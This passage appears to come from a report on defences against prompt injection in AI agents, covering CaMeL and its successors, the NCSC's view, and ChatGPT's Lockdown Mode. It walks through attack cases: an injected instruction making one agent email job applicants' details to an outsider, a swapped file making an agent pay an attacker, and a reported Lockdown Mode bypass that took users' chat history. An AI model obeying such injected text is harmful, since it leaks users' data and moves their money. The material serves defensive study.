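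CaMeL also uses more computing power. Its developers report that the median task takes 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a model cost of $5.40 for 17 tasks, about 32 cents each, not counting a model the researchers ran on their own hardware. Extra checks on what the screen displayed raised the total to between $11.57 and $18.37.

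### Gaps in the guarantee

The guarantee holds only where the interpreter tracks data correctly. Garby and colleagues found that it can miss what a program reveals by leaving something unchanged. Suppose a program changes a public note only when an account balance is low. If the note stays the same, anyone who reads it learns that the balance is high, but the interpreter has not marked the note as secret. They also found a leak in the software around the interpreter because that software retries failed plans. Whether a policy blocked a plan can reveal one fact about the private data, and retries can reveal more.

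Their own system, LLMbda, tracks these flows and comes with proofs checked by Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. An agent built on it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It could complete that many tasks partly because a plan can use a command called "endorse" to declare a piece of untrusted data acceptable. A reviewer can inspect each endorsement in the program, but a planning model that endorses too freely weakens the protection.

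CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected three agents with CaMeL separately and asked the first to send Julie a summary of some job applicants on Slack. The first agent got the data from the second, whose database contained an injected instruction, and included the summary in its request to the third. Each agent followed its own rules, but the third treated the whole request, including the untrusted text, as trusted input from its user. Its planning model therefore read the injected instruction, and the agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

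Multi-CaMeL extends CaMeL to groups of agents. It sends instructions and data between agents separately and keeps the data's records attached. In tests on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks on each of five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and zero with multi-CaMeL.

Another limitation is that CaMeL checks one tool call at a time. A company might require a manager's approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, or require that every incident ticket the agent opens is eventually resolved. CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks every path through the plan against such rules before anything runs. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends that path to the planning model, which can then repair the plan. The researchers wrote seven unsafe plans for a security team's agent.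 CaMeLoT rejected all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. Because the researchers deliberately chose mostly rules that CaMeL cannot express, the test shows what CaMeLoT adds but not how often it would matter.

Another approach is to build agents for narrower jobs. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, summarises a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, who recommend deliberately building agents that cannot carry out arbitrary tasks. That suits a company assistant that only books leave, but not a general assistant. A fixed plan should do worst on the tasks in AgentDyn, a newer benchmark described in *StepGuard* (2026), where agents have to revise their plans and sometimes follow helpful instructions from third parties.

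### Is prompt injection different from SQL injection?

In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous, because language models have no equivalent of parameterised queries. The NCSC had once suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with few privileges tricks into using its greater ones. Developers can usually fix such a program, but David C argues that they can't fully fix a language model. David C recommends limiting the model's actions with safeguards that don't depend on a model, and says developers may have to use something else for the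 task if the remaining risk is still too high.

CaMeL supports the claim about models, since an injection can still control what the quarantined model returns. But it gives the application as a whole much of what a parameterised query provides, because the program is complete before any outside text arrives, and that text can only supply values or select among the program's existing branches. Multi-CaMeL does the same between agents by passing instructions and data separately. The pessimism about a complete remedy is therefore justified for models, but less so for applications whose steps can be planned in advance. David C would probably accept this, having cited the CaMeL paper as one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection through design.

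The comparison with SQL fails in two ways. A database can store a customer's name without interpreting it, but an assistant has to interpret the meeting notes to find Bob's address, which gives an attacker a chance to influence the answer. Users also sometimes want a document's contents to determine what the assistant does, and separating instructions from data can't help then. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on this task without policies, the planning model wrote a program that let the file's contents determine which tools to call, with all of them available, and two attacks succeeded that the fixed plan should have prevented.

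David C also points to the history of SQL injection as a warning. Researchers described the attack in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after many websites had come to rely on unprotected databases. Defaults improved only after a decade of breaches. Similarly, a sound design for AI agents will protect few people until it is built into the products they use.

### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

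Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, is a much simpler limit than CaMeL. It closes most of the routes by which data could leave, without tracking where the data came from. OpenAI launched it for organisations on 13 February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts on 4 June, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). Lockdown Mode restricts ChatGPT to stored copies of web pages, so it sends no live requests to outside sites. It also turns off deep research, agent mode and file downloads, and ChatGPT may not display images in its answers.

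Willison (2026) approves of the mode's design because it removes one of the three conditions for data theft, the ability to send data out, with fixed rules that an attacker can't persuade a model to ignore. That ability is also the easiest of the three to give up, since an assistant without private data or outside content would be far less useful. But Willison points out that the mode's existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined data thief. OpenAI says most users don't need the mode.

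OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists several gaps in the mode's protection. An injected instruction can still make an answer wrong. In company workspaces, administrators decide which connected apps stay available, and an app that can post where outsiders can read gives an attacker another way to get data out. The mode also has no effect on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has its own network settings, including a list of permitted domains.

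TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported in November 2026 that researchers had bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and obtained a user's chat history. Capstone Technologies Group's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point found the flaw and that OpenAI fixed it on 18 September. An injected instruction can't change a fixed rule, but developers still have to apply the rule to every route by which data can leave. Microsoft's protections for Copilot also failed because they didn't cover every route.

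### Writing the policies and approving the exceptions

CaMeL's developers do not consider prompt injection solved, and they say a main drawback of CaMeL is the work of writing and maintaining policies. Their AgentDojo tests used 28 policies for tools that change something, such as one that sends money. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, warn that an organisation with hundreds of connected services could end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. Shared rules, such as allowing files to go only to colleagues, would reduce the work. Software can also propose rules. In CaMeLoT, a language model can extract requirements from the user's request in a fixed set of forms, and ordinary code turns them into a formal rule. A well-formed rule can still be wrong, and the interpreter would enforce it anyway.

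Some of the lost usefulness comes from the tasks users request. Garby and colleagues compare CaMeL with TypeGuard, a separately built system that enforces similar policies in a different way. CaMeL completed seven of the 21 Slack tasks, and TypeGuard completed eight. TypeGuard's developers note that many of these tasks require data flows that no secure policy would allow. For such tasks, the operator has to accept the risk, refuse the request or ask the user.

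As with saved memories, asking for approval too often defeats the purpose. If an assistant asks 30 times a day, 250 days a year, and one of those 7,500 requests comes from an attack, the user will probably have approved thousands of harmless requests first. Willison notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when jet-lagged. Tallam and Miller suggest letting the assistant read low-risk data freely, asking for a quick confirmation when untrusted data would change something of the user's own, and requiring stronger approval for payments or outgoing email. This is sensible, though they have not tested it with users.

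CaMeL's records could also make each approval request more informative. Along with asking "Send this email?", the application could show the user that the address came from meeting notes last edited by an outsider, which would be a good reason to check it. The application would have to write this message itself, because a model that had read the notes could repeat whatever the attacker wanted the user to believe.

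CaMeL also trusts the user's request completely. In the one-click attacks on Copilot, the application submitted an attacker's question as the user's own. In CaMeL, that question would go to the planning model, so the attacker would control the plan and only the policies could stop the attack.

### A known source can still be wrong

Tracking where data came from doesn't show whether it is true. If the edited meeting notes named the wrong document instead of the wrong address, and Bob was allowed to read it, every policy would permit the email and Bob would receive the wrong file. An attack that puts a false leave allowance on a wiki page is even easier. The assistant reads the page and reports the figure to an employee who is entitled to see it, so there is no forbidden action to block.

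In the two attacks that succeeded against LLMbda, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent followed the user's instruction and so made the attacker's payment. Garby and colleagues say that a system that tracks data could stop this only by refusing every payment taken from an untrusted file, which would also block payment of legitimate invoices. CaMeL's developers met the same case in their own tests and excluded it from the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop.

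Records of origin can still help a company decide which sources to rely on. The interpreter could enforce a rule that payment details come only from pages with restricted editing, and voting over passages could help where several independent sources state the same fact. But false bank details entered through an editor's stolen account will have an acceptable record of origin. To verify a new supplier's bank details, someone at the company still needs to call the supplier on a phone number that did not come from the document containing those details.
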